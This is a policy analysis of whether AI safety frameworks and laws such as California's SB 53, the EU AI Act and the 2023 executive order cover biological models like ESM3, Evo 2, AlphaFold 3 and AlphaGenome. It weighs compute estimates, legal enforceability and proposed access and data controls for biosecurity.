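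### How far scientific models are from the line

The best-documented figure for a biology model is about 10²⁴ operations for ESM3, EvolutionaryScale's protein model, but sources differ on which version this describes. *The Case for ESM3 as a General-Purpose AI Model with Systemic Risk* (Qureshi, Griffith and colleagues, 2026) gives 1.07 × 10²⁴ for the smallest version, which anyone can download, while *Biological AI Is Slipping Through Europe’s AI Law* (Hopkins, 2025) gives 10²⁴ for the largest.

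A common rule of thumb suggests that Hopkins is right. Training takes roughly six operations for each parameter (each of the numbers that make up the weights) and each token, or small piece of training data. The smallest ESM3 has 1.4 billion parameters, and Qureshi and colleagues give a training set of 771 billion tokens:

6 × 1.4 billion × 771 billion ≈ 6.5 × 10²¹

That is less than a hundredth of the published figure. The same calculation for the largest version, with 98 billion parameters, gives 4.5 × 10²³, which is much closer, and the developers may have trained on some of the data more than once.

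The largest version of Evo 2 has 40 billion parameters and was trained on about 9.3 trillion letters of DNA, so the rule gives about 2.2 × 10²⁴ operations. Companies rarely publish totals for their general models, but Epoch AI's ratio of about 100 to 1 between frontier AI training and the largest biology runs suggests very roughly 2 × 10²⁶ for a frontier general model.

| Model | Approximate operations in training | Compared with the 10²⁶ line |
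|---|---|---|
| ESM3, smallest version | 6.5 × 10²¹ | About 15,000 times too small |
| ESM3, largest version | 1.07 × 10²⁴ | About 93 times too small |
| Evo 2, largest version | 2.2 × 10²⁴ | About 45 times too small |
| A frontier general model | 2 × 10²⁶ | About twice the line |

These estimates could be off by a factor of two or three, which would matter only for the general model. Google DeepMind doesn't seem to have published a total for AlphaFold 3, but if Epoch AI's ratio holds, it is probably lower than Evo 2's and can't be much higher.

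AlphaGenome is easier to classify because training one copy took only four hours. A top AI chip performs around 10¹⁵ operations a second, so reaching 10²⁶ operations in four hours would take about seven million chips running at full speed.

### The generality test

A successor to Evo 2 trained with 50 times the computing power would pass the computing threshold, but it would still have to meet all three conditions for a foundation model.

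DNA from many thousands of species is a broad data set by a biologist's standards, and people could adapt the model to many tasks in genetics. The requirement that it be "designed for generality of output" is harder to satisfy, because the model would produce only DNA sequences and scores for them. The statute doesn't define "generality", so a court could decide that generality within biology is enough. That seems unlikely, because the legislature was writing about "the very most advanced artificial intelligence systems" and had companies like OpenAI in mind.

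A frontier general model that a company retrained to work only with DNA would be a harder case. The computing used to train the original model would still count toward its total, but its developer could argue that the new version was no longer designed for general output. No company is known to have released such a model.

By January 1, 2027, and every year after that, California's Department of Technology must recommend whether to update the definitions of "frontier model" and the law's two terms for developers. The required review doesn't cover "foundation model", the term that contains the generality test, so the department could suggest a lower computing threshold without considering whether the law should cover specialist models. The legislature acknowledged that models behind the frontier might one day pose catastrophic risks and need further legislation, but that passage is also about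 foundation models.

#### When a general model uses a scientific one

SB 53 can still matter if a frontier model runs a scientific model as a tool. The statute's definition of catastrophic risk includes a frontier model giving "expert-level assistance" with a biological weapon in an incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people. If other software is involved, the risk counts only if the frontier model materially contributed to the harm. Google, for example, would have to consider what Gemini contributed when using a protein-design model, but SB 53 wouldn't require Google to assess the protein-design model itself.

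California's law also makes an exception for information that is publicly available in a similar form from "a source other than a foundation model". If specialist models aren't foundation models, their published predictions might count as such a source. A general model that repeated a dangerous prediction from a public biology database could then fall within the exception. Developers of scientific models might therefore reduce what the law requires of general models by publishing more predictions. The exception makes sense for textbook facts, but it works less well if nobody assessed the public source.

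### What the likeness to Google DeepMind's glossary proves

Google DeepMind takes much of its definition of a frontier model from legal language. The table shows it alongside California's statute and the EU's AI Act, as Qureshi and colleagues quote it.

| Part of the definition | California | EU | Google DeepMind |
|---|---|---|---|
| Data | "a broad data set" | "a large amount of data" | "a large data set" |
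| Generality | "generality of output" | "significant generality" | "significant generality" |
| Tasks | "a wide range of distinctive tasks" | "a wide range of distinctive tasks" | "a wide range of distinctive tasks" |
| Level of ability | Not in the definition | "high-impact capabilities", for systemic risk | "high-impact capabilities" |
| Computing power | More than 10²⁶ operations | Systemic risk presumed above 10²⁵ | No figure |
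| Comparison with the company's other models | None | None | General reasoning and agentic abilities near or above those of other Google models |

The overlap is too close to be a coincidence, and most of it comes from the EU text. The timing also fits, because Google DeepMind added its definition in April 2026, after California enacted SB 53 and the EU's rules for general-purpose models started to apply.

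But the wording doesn't show that Google DeepMind leaves out scientific models because of the law. The company seems to have written earlier editions of its framework with general models in mind, and the commitments it signed in Seoul covered only general-purpose ones. It may have used legal terms to describe a scope it had already chosen. The clause that most clearly excludes AlphaGenome, the comparison with other Google models, has no equivalent in either law, so the company can't have copied it from them.

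SB 53 requires a framework that applies to frontier models, but it doesn't prevent the company from covering other models too. The glossary already goes further than the law in one respect, because it has no compute threshold and could include a general model that SB 53 doesn't cover.

### The European rules

In the EU, framework duties apply to providers of general-purpose models with systemic risk. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* explains that these providers can show that they comply by signing the Code of Practice, which requires them to give the EU's AI Office a framework that meets certain criteria. They can also use "alternative adequate means", according to the European Commission's *General FAQ*. To count as general-purpose under the test in the Commission's *Learn more about the guidelines for providers of general-purpose AI models* (2025), a model must be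 trained with more than 10²³ operations and be able to generate language, or to turn text into images or video. The largest versions of ESM3 and Evo 2 easily exceed the computing threshold, but they generate amino acid and DNA sequences. Exceeding that threshold isn't enough by itself. Weil's *Are you a GPAI model provider* reproduces the guidelines' example of a weather model trained with 10²⁴ operations, and Qureshi and colleagues report that the guidelines place such models out of scope.

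Hopkins, a health security adviser at Johns Hopkins University, argues that this leaves out the models that could make a biological attack most destructive. Qureshi and colleagues agree that the EU doesn't meaningfully regulate ESM3. They find this odd because an annex to the Act lists biological sequences among the factors for deciding whether a general-purpose model poses systemic risk. The Commission could still take a broader view, since the guidelines aren't binding and allow for models that fail the usual test but are exceptionally general. Hopkins also suggests that a protein sequence is a kind of language. The guidelines probably don't intend that reading, since they justify the language test on the grounds that models use language to communicate, store knowledge and reason. Even under a broader reading, the Act exempts models developed solely for scientific research.

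### The 2023 exception

President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI told the government to collect reports from companies on models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. For models trained mainly on biological sequences, the threshold was 10²³, a thousand times lower. Peppin and colleagues cite this as one sign of how much attention policymakers were giving to biological risk.

The largest ESM3 model used about ten times the computing power set as the lower threshold. Evo 2 would have been at about 22 times the threshold, but it came out in February 2025, a month after the revocation. The smallest ESM3, the version people can download, was probably below the threshold, which shows the weakness of using computing power to identify risky biology models. The wording might have excluded AlphaFold 3 regardless of its computing power, because it was trained largely on molecular structures rather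 than sequences.

Under the order's reporting rules, the government would have learned that a large biology model existed, who owned it and what safety tests the developer had run. The rules didn't require companies to adopt a framework or withhold a dangerous model. The drafters gave biological models their own threshold, which showed that lawmakers can cover specialist models without including every small program.

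Real Instituto Elcano's *Risk without borders* describes the revocation as part of a largely hands-off approach that has also included attempts to block state AI laws. In April 2026, Manlangit and colleagues compared 14 American and four British policies with the risks of protein-design tools. They found that nothing equivalent had replaced the revoked order's biosecurity provisions, and that most of the policies applied only after a model had produced its output, for example when someone ordered DNA.

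### Measures in 2026

No federal or state measure adopted in 2026 appears to require safety frameworks for biological models. New York amended the RAISE Act in March but adopted California's definition rather than adding such a requirement. Roll Call's *AI threats confront a Congress far from erecting guardrails* (2026) reported in September that consensus in Congress was "elusive" and that Trump still opposed regulation.

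*Deterrence by Resilience* (Sherwood-Randall, McQuade and colleagues, 2026), a Harvard report on biosecurity, devotes about 15 pages to legislative proposals on biosecurity and AI. But a federal law could weaken existing requirements, because SB 53 does not apply where federal law preempts it.

### Could a company be held to a voluntary addition?

Suppose Google DeepMind promised in its framework to test every new genome model before releasing the weights, and then released AlphaGenome 2's weights without testing it. It is unclear whether California could fine the company.

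The case for a fine rests on the penalty clause, which applies to a large frontier developer that "fails to comply with its own frontier AI framework". The clause isn't limited to the parts of the framework that the law requires, so breaking a voluntary promise in the framework also looks like a violation.

Google's lawyers would point out that the statute defines a frontier AI framework as protocols for managing "catastrophic risks", and defines those as risks from frontier models. A promise about AlphaGenome 2 might therefore not legally be part of the framework, even if it appeared in the same PDF. This is probably the stronger argument because it follows the statute's terms, but *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* notes that what counts as a violation "remains legally unclear" even for ordinary cases.

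The attorney general might find it easier to pursue a false statement. SB 53 bars large developers from making materially misleading claims about whether they have followed their frameworks, unless the claim was reasonable and made in good faith. If Google DeepMind announced that it had assessed AlphaGenome 2 under the framework when it hadn't, the attorney general wouldn't need to show that the law required the assessment. The company could still argue that the promise was never part of its legal framework, but that would contradict what it had told the public.

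It may also be unclear which of OpenAI's two documents California can enforce. If the company broke a promise about a protein model under its Preparedness Framework, it might say that the state can enforce only the Frontier Governance Framework, which it wrote to satisfy the law. The attorney general could reply that both documents count as frameworks under the law because both contain protocols for managing catastrophic risks.

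Companies can also limit their legal risk by how they word their frameworks. It is almost impossible for a company to break a framework under which staff "may" assess a genome model, as in Google DeepMind's optional route. A company can also remove a firmer promise, as long as it publishes the new version and a justification within 30 days of any material change.

The possibility of a fine gives companies a reason to keep scientific models out of their frameworks, or to put any promises about those models in a separate policy. Google's lawyers would probably question taking on a legal risk that the law doesn't require, even though a million-dollar fine wouldn't deter the company by itself.

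## Should the frameworks be extended, and in what form?

There is a good case for extending the frameworks to a few scientific models, mainly those that design biological molecules or learn from data on dangerous viruses, but a weak one for covering every scientific model a company builds. An annex with thresholds written for biology would work better than a wider definition of a frontier model. Such an annex probably wouldn't have changed who could use AlphaFold 3 or AlphaGenome, but it could have required Google DeepMind to explain in writing why the models' weights were safe to release.

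### The case for extension and the main objections

The companies already accept some responsibility for preventing severe biological harm. Google DeepMind tests whether Gemini could help someone make a biological weapon, and an attack would be just as bad if the help came from a genome model. If the company has a duty to check Gemini, it seems to have a similar duty to check the genome model.

The best objection to extending the frameworks is that they might become less effective for general models. Their tests, safeguards and staff are suited to those models, which far more people use than scientific ones. If biosecurity staff also had to assess dozens of scientific models, nearly all of which passed, they would have less time for Gemini, and the assessments could become a formality.

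That argument is strong against covering every model but much weaker against covering a few. Pannu (2025), in *Testimony of Jassi Pannu, MD*, told a US House subcommittee that only a "narrow set" of advanced biological models currently warrants oversight. The Frontier Model Forum similarly focuses its July brief on tools that materially help people design, engineer or optimize biology, and mostly leaves aside tools for harmless classification, interpretation or quality control. By this standard, AlphaProteo is clearly a design tool, while AlphaGenome is borderline because it mostly interprets DNA.

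The case for extension also assumes that some scientific models could make a severe attack more likely or more deadly, though nobody has shown that any model has done so. Sonia Ben Ouagrham-Gormley, who wrote a book on why biological weapons are hard to develop, made this objection in Axios' *AI biosecurity concerns prompt call for national rules* (2024), arguing that "we absolutely need to better understand the capability itself" before regulating these models.

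But companies didn't wait for evidence of misuse before they wrote thresholds for general models. When Google DeepMind published its first framework, it said the severe risks in it were beyond the capabilities of existing models. The research Ouagrham-Gormley wants is also much the same as the testing an extension would require, so the objection is a stronger argument against restricting access than against testing.

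Skeptics can also argue that a company may achieve little by withholding its own model, because universities and startups often publish something similar within months, as they did after AlphaFold 3. This is a good reason to use restrictions sparingly, though it applies less to the first model of its kind or to one trained on private laboratory data. Carter and Butchello treat new experimental data as a factor that raises a tool's risk level, because a shortage of data often limits biology models. Google DeepMind faces the same problem of substitutes with Gemini. It acknowledges in its framework that some safeguards lose much of their social value if other developers don't adopt them, but it still applies the framework to Gemini.

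The last argument for extending the frameworks is that outsiders can't check a review that a company designs for the occasion. Carter and Butchello describe the assessments that well-resourced developers have done as "ad hoc and highly specific to their own tools". Johnson's article on AlphaFold 3 cites a report that an "outside biosafety expert" assessed Google DeepMind's decision to withhold part of AlphaMissense, but the expert is anonymous, so nobody else can ask what they thought.

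This secrecy makes companies less credible when they do restrict a model for safety. Curtis, Johnson and colleagues (2024), in *Response to NIST Request for Information (RFI) on Safety Considerations*, surveyed protein researchers, mostly in Europe. Most of the 51 who answered a question about the safety reasons for restricting protein-design tools didn't find them credible. The survey was small, but a company could better answer such doubts if it set its threshold in advance and published the result.

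Extending a framework wouldn't achieve this by itself, because framework assessments also depend heavily on the company's own judgment. The extension would have to require the company to publish a summary of each assessment, even when the model passed easily.

A more practical worry is that delaying a useful model could slow research on vaccines and genetic diseases. But Google DeepMind released the weights of AlphaFold 3 and AlphaGenome at least six months after first opening each model to outside users. It could have completed a short assessment in either period without causing any delay.

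### Why refusals don't transfer to sequence models

An extension couldn't simply copy the safeguards that companies use for general models. One of the most important is training the model to refuse dangerous requests, by showing it examples of harmful and harmless requests and rewarding it for declining the harmful ones. This works, though imperfectly, because people's words often reveal what they want and because a language model can write a refusal.

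A model that works only with biological sequences can't recognize a user's intent or refuse a request. The user enters a string of DNA or amino acids, and the model returns more sequence or a set of scores. Someone developing a vaccine and someone trying to defeat it might enter the same viral protein. Curtis and colleagues add that a structure predictor that withheld certain structures "would be failing at its core scientific task".

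ESM3 is a partial exception because it also accepts keywords that describe what a protein should do. Rivera (2025) reports in *Risk Mitigation for Biological Design Tools* that the developers of the downloadable version removed its ability to follow prompts about viruses and toxins. This is about the closest thing to a refusal in a protein model. But Chan and colleagues describe a later test in which ESM3 often reconstructed known hazardous proteins from parts of their sequences and structures, even though its developers had filtered the training data.

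Developers therefore have to rely on controls outside the model's answers:

- Access. Chan and colleagues consider this the most important control, because most of the others work only while the developer keeps the weights.
- Training data. Developers can leave out dangerous viruses, as Evo 2's did, but users can add the data back. Some researchers have tried altering a genome model's weights so that this retraining works less well. It helped against standard methods, but attackers who understood the defense recovered some of the abilities.
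- Monitoring. A developer that runs the model on its own servers can look for unusual patterns, such as a very large number of queries or repeated requests involving a high-risk pathogen.

The main safety decision for a scientific model is therefore whether to release its weights, and an extended framework would have to specify when the company should withhold them.

### What protein designers object to

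Curtis and colleagues wrote on behalf of people associated with Rosetta Commons, a network of more than 100 laboratories that develop and use protein-design software. They don't oppose all testing, but they object mainly to testing methods borrowed from language models. Language models can all take the same written test, but protein models can't share one test because they take different inputs and produce different outputs. RFdiffusion, for instance, can start from the spot where a new protein should bind and propose the protein's backbone. ProteinMPNN starts from a backbone and proposes amino acids that would fold into it, so a test for one wouldn't work on the other.

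They also object to measuring a model's danger by computing power. GEMME, which was one of the best models for predicting how mutations affect viral proteins when they wrote, can be trained on an ordinary laptop in minutes. They would limit evaluations to the models most likely to be dangerous, base them on realistic attackers, and compare each model with existing tools. They knew of no developer that had decided in advance what result would require a safeguard.

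Another concern is that outside researchers could lose access to weights, since they often make discoveries by working with a model's internals. For example, one method designs new proteins by running AlphaFold's prediction process in reverse. This shows the benefits of openness, but it also shows that outsiders can turn a downloadable predictor into a design tool. A reviewer who cleared AlphaFold 2 because it only made predictions would have missed this possibility.

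Rivera, writing for the Engineering Biology Research Consortium (EBRC), makes the fullest case for proportionate measures. Rivera concludes that managed access, in which a developer controls who can use a tool and how, isn't the right safeguard for current design tools. Security experts haven't specified which threats it should prevent, so developers can't know which tools need it or which users to trust. Few academic groups could afford the servers and staff it requires, and hiding the weights would stop other scientists from adapting a model to their own work.

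Rivera would start by having federal agencies work out how someone could misuse these tools and which abilities would matter. Meanwhile, the government could expand the computing facilities at its national laboratories, which could host riskier tools for academics. Rivera expects new tools may need tighter control in the near to medium term. Rivera also rejects the argument that a design is harmless until someone makes it, and would rather catch a threat at the design stage than wait.

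Much of the argument about cost doesn't apply to Google DeepMind, which already runs AlphaFold 3 and AlphaGenome on its own servers and employs biosecurity staff. The lack of agreed threat models affects the company too, but it has far more resources than a university laboratory to develop them. One can accept Rivera's case for sparing academics and still ask more of large companies.

### Four ways to extend the frameworks

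The table gives the likely effect of each design on the two releases. The entries for a separate policy assume that Google DeepMind adopted the tiers proposed by the Nuclear Threat Initiative (NTI).

| Design | AlphaFold 3 | AlphaGenome |
|---|---|---|
| Wider definition of a frontier model | Possibly no change | Assessment before the API opened, but not clearly before the weights came out |
| Annex for scientific models | Published assessment before the weights came out | Short published assessment at each stage |
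| Separate policy | Drug companies could probably have had the weights | No new checks, or a check of each user's affiliation |
| Outside standards | No required test, but possible limits on sharing viral predictions | No change |

#### Widening the definition

Google DeepMind could drop its requirement for general reasoning ability and cover any model with a plausible chance of reaching a danger threshold, much as OpenAI does. This would still leave a large gap when the weights of an existing model are released. Google DeepMind must assess a new model before its first release, but later versions need another assessment only if they have meaningful new capabilities. Letting people download a model that was previously available only on a server doesn't change its capabilities, so wider coverage might not have led to a new assessment when Google DeepMind released the weights of AlphaFold 3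 or AlphaGenome.

The assessment would also be a poor fit, because the biological threshold has problems with baselines and expert users. AlphaGenome would almost certainly have passed, and people would have learned very little from the result.

#### Adding an annex

An annex could keep the framework's structure and change the parts that don't suit scientific models. It could cover models that design biological molecules, guide their design, or are trained on data about toxins or about viruses that infect people, animals or crops. It could require one assessment before a model's first release and another before any release of its weights. The assessments could consider the help a model gives to experts as well as novices.

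In *AI and biosecurity* (2024), Bloomfield, Pannu and colleagues proposed that evaluators test whether a model could plausibly make a pathogen spread more easily, cause worse disease, or evade the immune system and medical treatments, with thresholds set in advance. As an example of a matching safeguard, Pannu testified that the developer of a model that could design working viruses of many kinds might have to keep its code or weights private.

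Under such an annex, Google DeepMind would have had to assess AlphaFold 3 together with protein-design tools before releasing the weights, and explain why users no longer needed the server's block on some viral proteins. For AlphaGenome, a page or two on its human and mouse training data might have been enough before the API opened. Before releasing the weights, staff would have needed to consider whether retraining the model on viral data could make it dangerous. Both releases would probably have gone ahead. AlphaProteo would be a better test of the annex, because the company would have to say whether it had kept the model private for safety reasons.

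The main weakness of extending the frameworks is that the first thresholds would be rough. According to Pannu, there is no comprehensive shared understanding of which abilities of biological models are dangerous or how to evaluate them. But G42 included biological models before the tests were settled, and a rough threshold would still be more informative than the undefined word "material" in the AlphaFold 3 review.

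#### Keeping a separate policy

A company could leave its framework unchanged and publish a separate policy for scientific models. Google DeepMind and Isomorphic Labs' bioresilience statement is the closest existing example, but it doesn't set release rules for those models. A separate policy could apply to both companies and would carry less legal risk than a promise inside the framework, but the lower risk would also make it easier to ignore or abandon.

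Such a policy could use the tiers in NTI's proposal. Carter and Butchello developed the proposal from interviews with tool developers, funders and other experts, followed by a workshop in September 2025. They assign each tool a risk level and set stricter conditions for downloading it than for using it through an API.

| Risk level | Example | Who may download the full model | Who may use the API |
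|---|---|---|---|
| 1, very low | Predicts whether a protein will interact with other proteins or small molecules | Anyone | Anyone |
| 2, low | Broad protein or DNA model without laboratory validation | Identifiable, legitimate users | Anyone |
| 3, medium | Designs gene-therapy viruses that evade existing immunity | Legitimate users with a reason | Identifiable, legitimate users |
| 4, high | Learned from dangerous pathogens' genomes, with new laboratory data on variants | Legitimate users with a specific project | Legitimate users with a reason |

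At level 2, the developer would check an email address or phone number and look for a relevant affiliation. At level 3, it might hold a video call or ask for government identification, and check that the person is part of the scientific community. At level 4, it would also check the project, for example by looking at grant documents or contacting a colleague.

The level 1 example closely matches AlphaFold 3. If Google DeepMind had agreed with that rating, anyone could have downloaded the weights, including drug companies. A more cautious reviewer might have chosen level 2, since AlphaFold 3 works on molecules from many kinds of organism and Carter and Butchello count generality as a risk factor. The company's actual terms were close to level 2, except that they banned commercial users. A policy based only on safety could therefore have been more open than the one Google DeepMind chose.

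AlphaGenome would probably also be level 1, because it covers only humans and mice. At level 2, each person downloading its weights would have needed a relevant affiliation, and clicking to accept the terms would not have been enough. Evo 2 is more like the level 2 example, yet anyone can download it.

User checks can be unfair to legitimate scientists. Several of Carter and Butchello's interviewees worried that scientists at newer or poorer institutions, particularly in the Global South, may find it harder to prove that they are legitimate. One noted that some scientists may not want to identify themselves because they fear their research interests could lead to funding cuts or intimidation. These are good reasons to keep most tools at level 1 and to have a person review unclear applications.

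#### Relying on outside standards

Of the four designs, only outside standards could cover universities and nonprofits as well as companies. In a 2024 article, Bloomfield and colleagues argued that voluntary promises weren't enough, because developers face pressure to publish quickly and often lack biosecurity expertise. They compared this with research on human subjects and live Ebola virus, where society doesn't rely on scientists' ethics alone.

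They proposed that a US agency test a narrow class of biological models before release and impose safeguards if necessary, with "a presumption toward openness". A model would qualify if its developer used more than about 10²⁶ operations to train it on very large amounts of biological data. It could also qualify with less computing power if its developer trained it on especially sensitive data that isn't widely available, such as new data linking a virus's genes to its ability to spread.

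Neither AlphaFold 3 nor AlphaGenome would have qualified under the proposal. Rivera puts AlphaFold 3's training total at 1.38 × 10²³ operations, about 1/700 of the threshold, and AlphaGenome was trained on public human and mouse data. RFdiffusion, which can design entirely new proteins, used only 2.14 × 10²⁰ operations. The computing test would miss all three models, so for now the proposal depends almost entirely on its data test.

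Some of the same researchers have since focused on biological data. *Securing Dual-Use Pathogen Data of Concern* (Bloomfield, Berke and colleagues, 2026) proposes five Biosecurity Data Levels. Level 0 covers the vast majority of biological data and has no restrictions. Level 1 includes the sequences and protein structures of viruses that infect eukaryotes, the kind of data that Evo 2's developers left out of its training set. Level 2 covers traits such as the ability to jump between species, and level 3 covers how human viruses spread, cause disease and evade immunity. Level 4 covers variants more dangerous than their natural relatives.

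The controls would get stricter with each level. At level 1, data providers would keep access logs and limit how much each user could retrieve. At the top two levels, scientists would have to bring their code to a secure computing environment, which could stop them from removing the weights of any model trained on the most hazardous data. An independent Pathogen Data Board would write the rules, and researchers would get guaranteed deadlines and a right of appeal. The rules would apply only to newly created data, and governments would lift them for a pathogen causing a significant outbreak.

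AlphaGenome's human and mouse data would be level 0. AlphaFold 3 learned from data that already existed, so the rules wouldn't have affected its training. But they could have affected how people used it, because level 1 includes model-predicted viral protein structures. Someone who used AlphaFold 3 to build a large new collection of these structures might have to control access to it, even if AlphaFold 3 itself remained easy to get, and that could hinder vaccine researchers.

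The proposal also assumes that a model needs sensitive data to become dangerous. Bloomfield and colleagues acknowledge that some models already predict viral fitness from sequences alone, and that the levels would need revision if this approach worked broadly. Still, people who disagree about restricting models support controlling data. More than 100 researchers endorsed data controls at a conference in 2025. Rivera favors carefully targeted controls, modeled on a US health-data program in which researchers complete training once and can start new projects without applying again. Judd (2026) proposes managed access for biological data in a later EBRC memo, *Securing the U.S. Bioeconomy*.

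Google DeepMind has shown interest in shared standards too. In July 2026, its chief executive, Demis Hassabis, told Axios that AI needed a more systematic form of regulation, with industry funding, technical experts and accountability to the US government. AI News reports that the company is working with the Frontier Model Forum on how to handle riskier training data, such as virology data sets. Neither effort would necessarily lead to tests of scientific models. In the meantime, Google DeepMind could publish an annex and replace its thresholds once a better shared standard exists.
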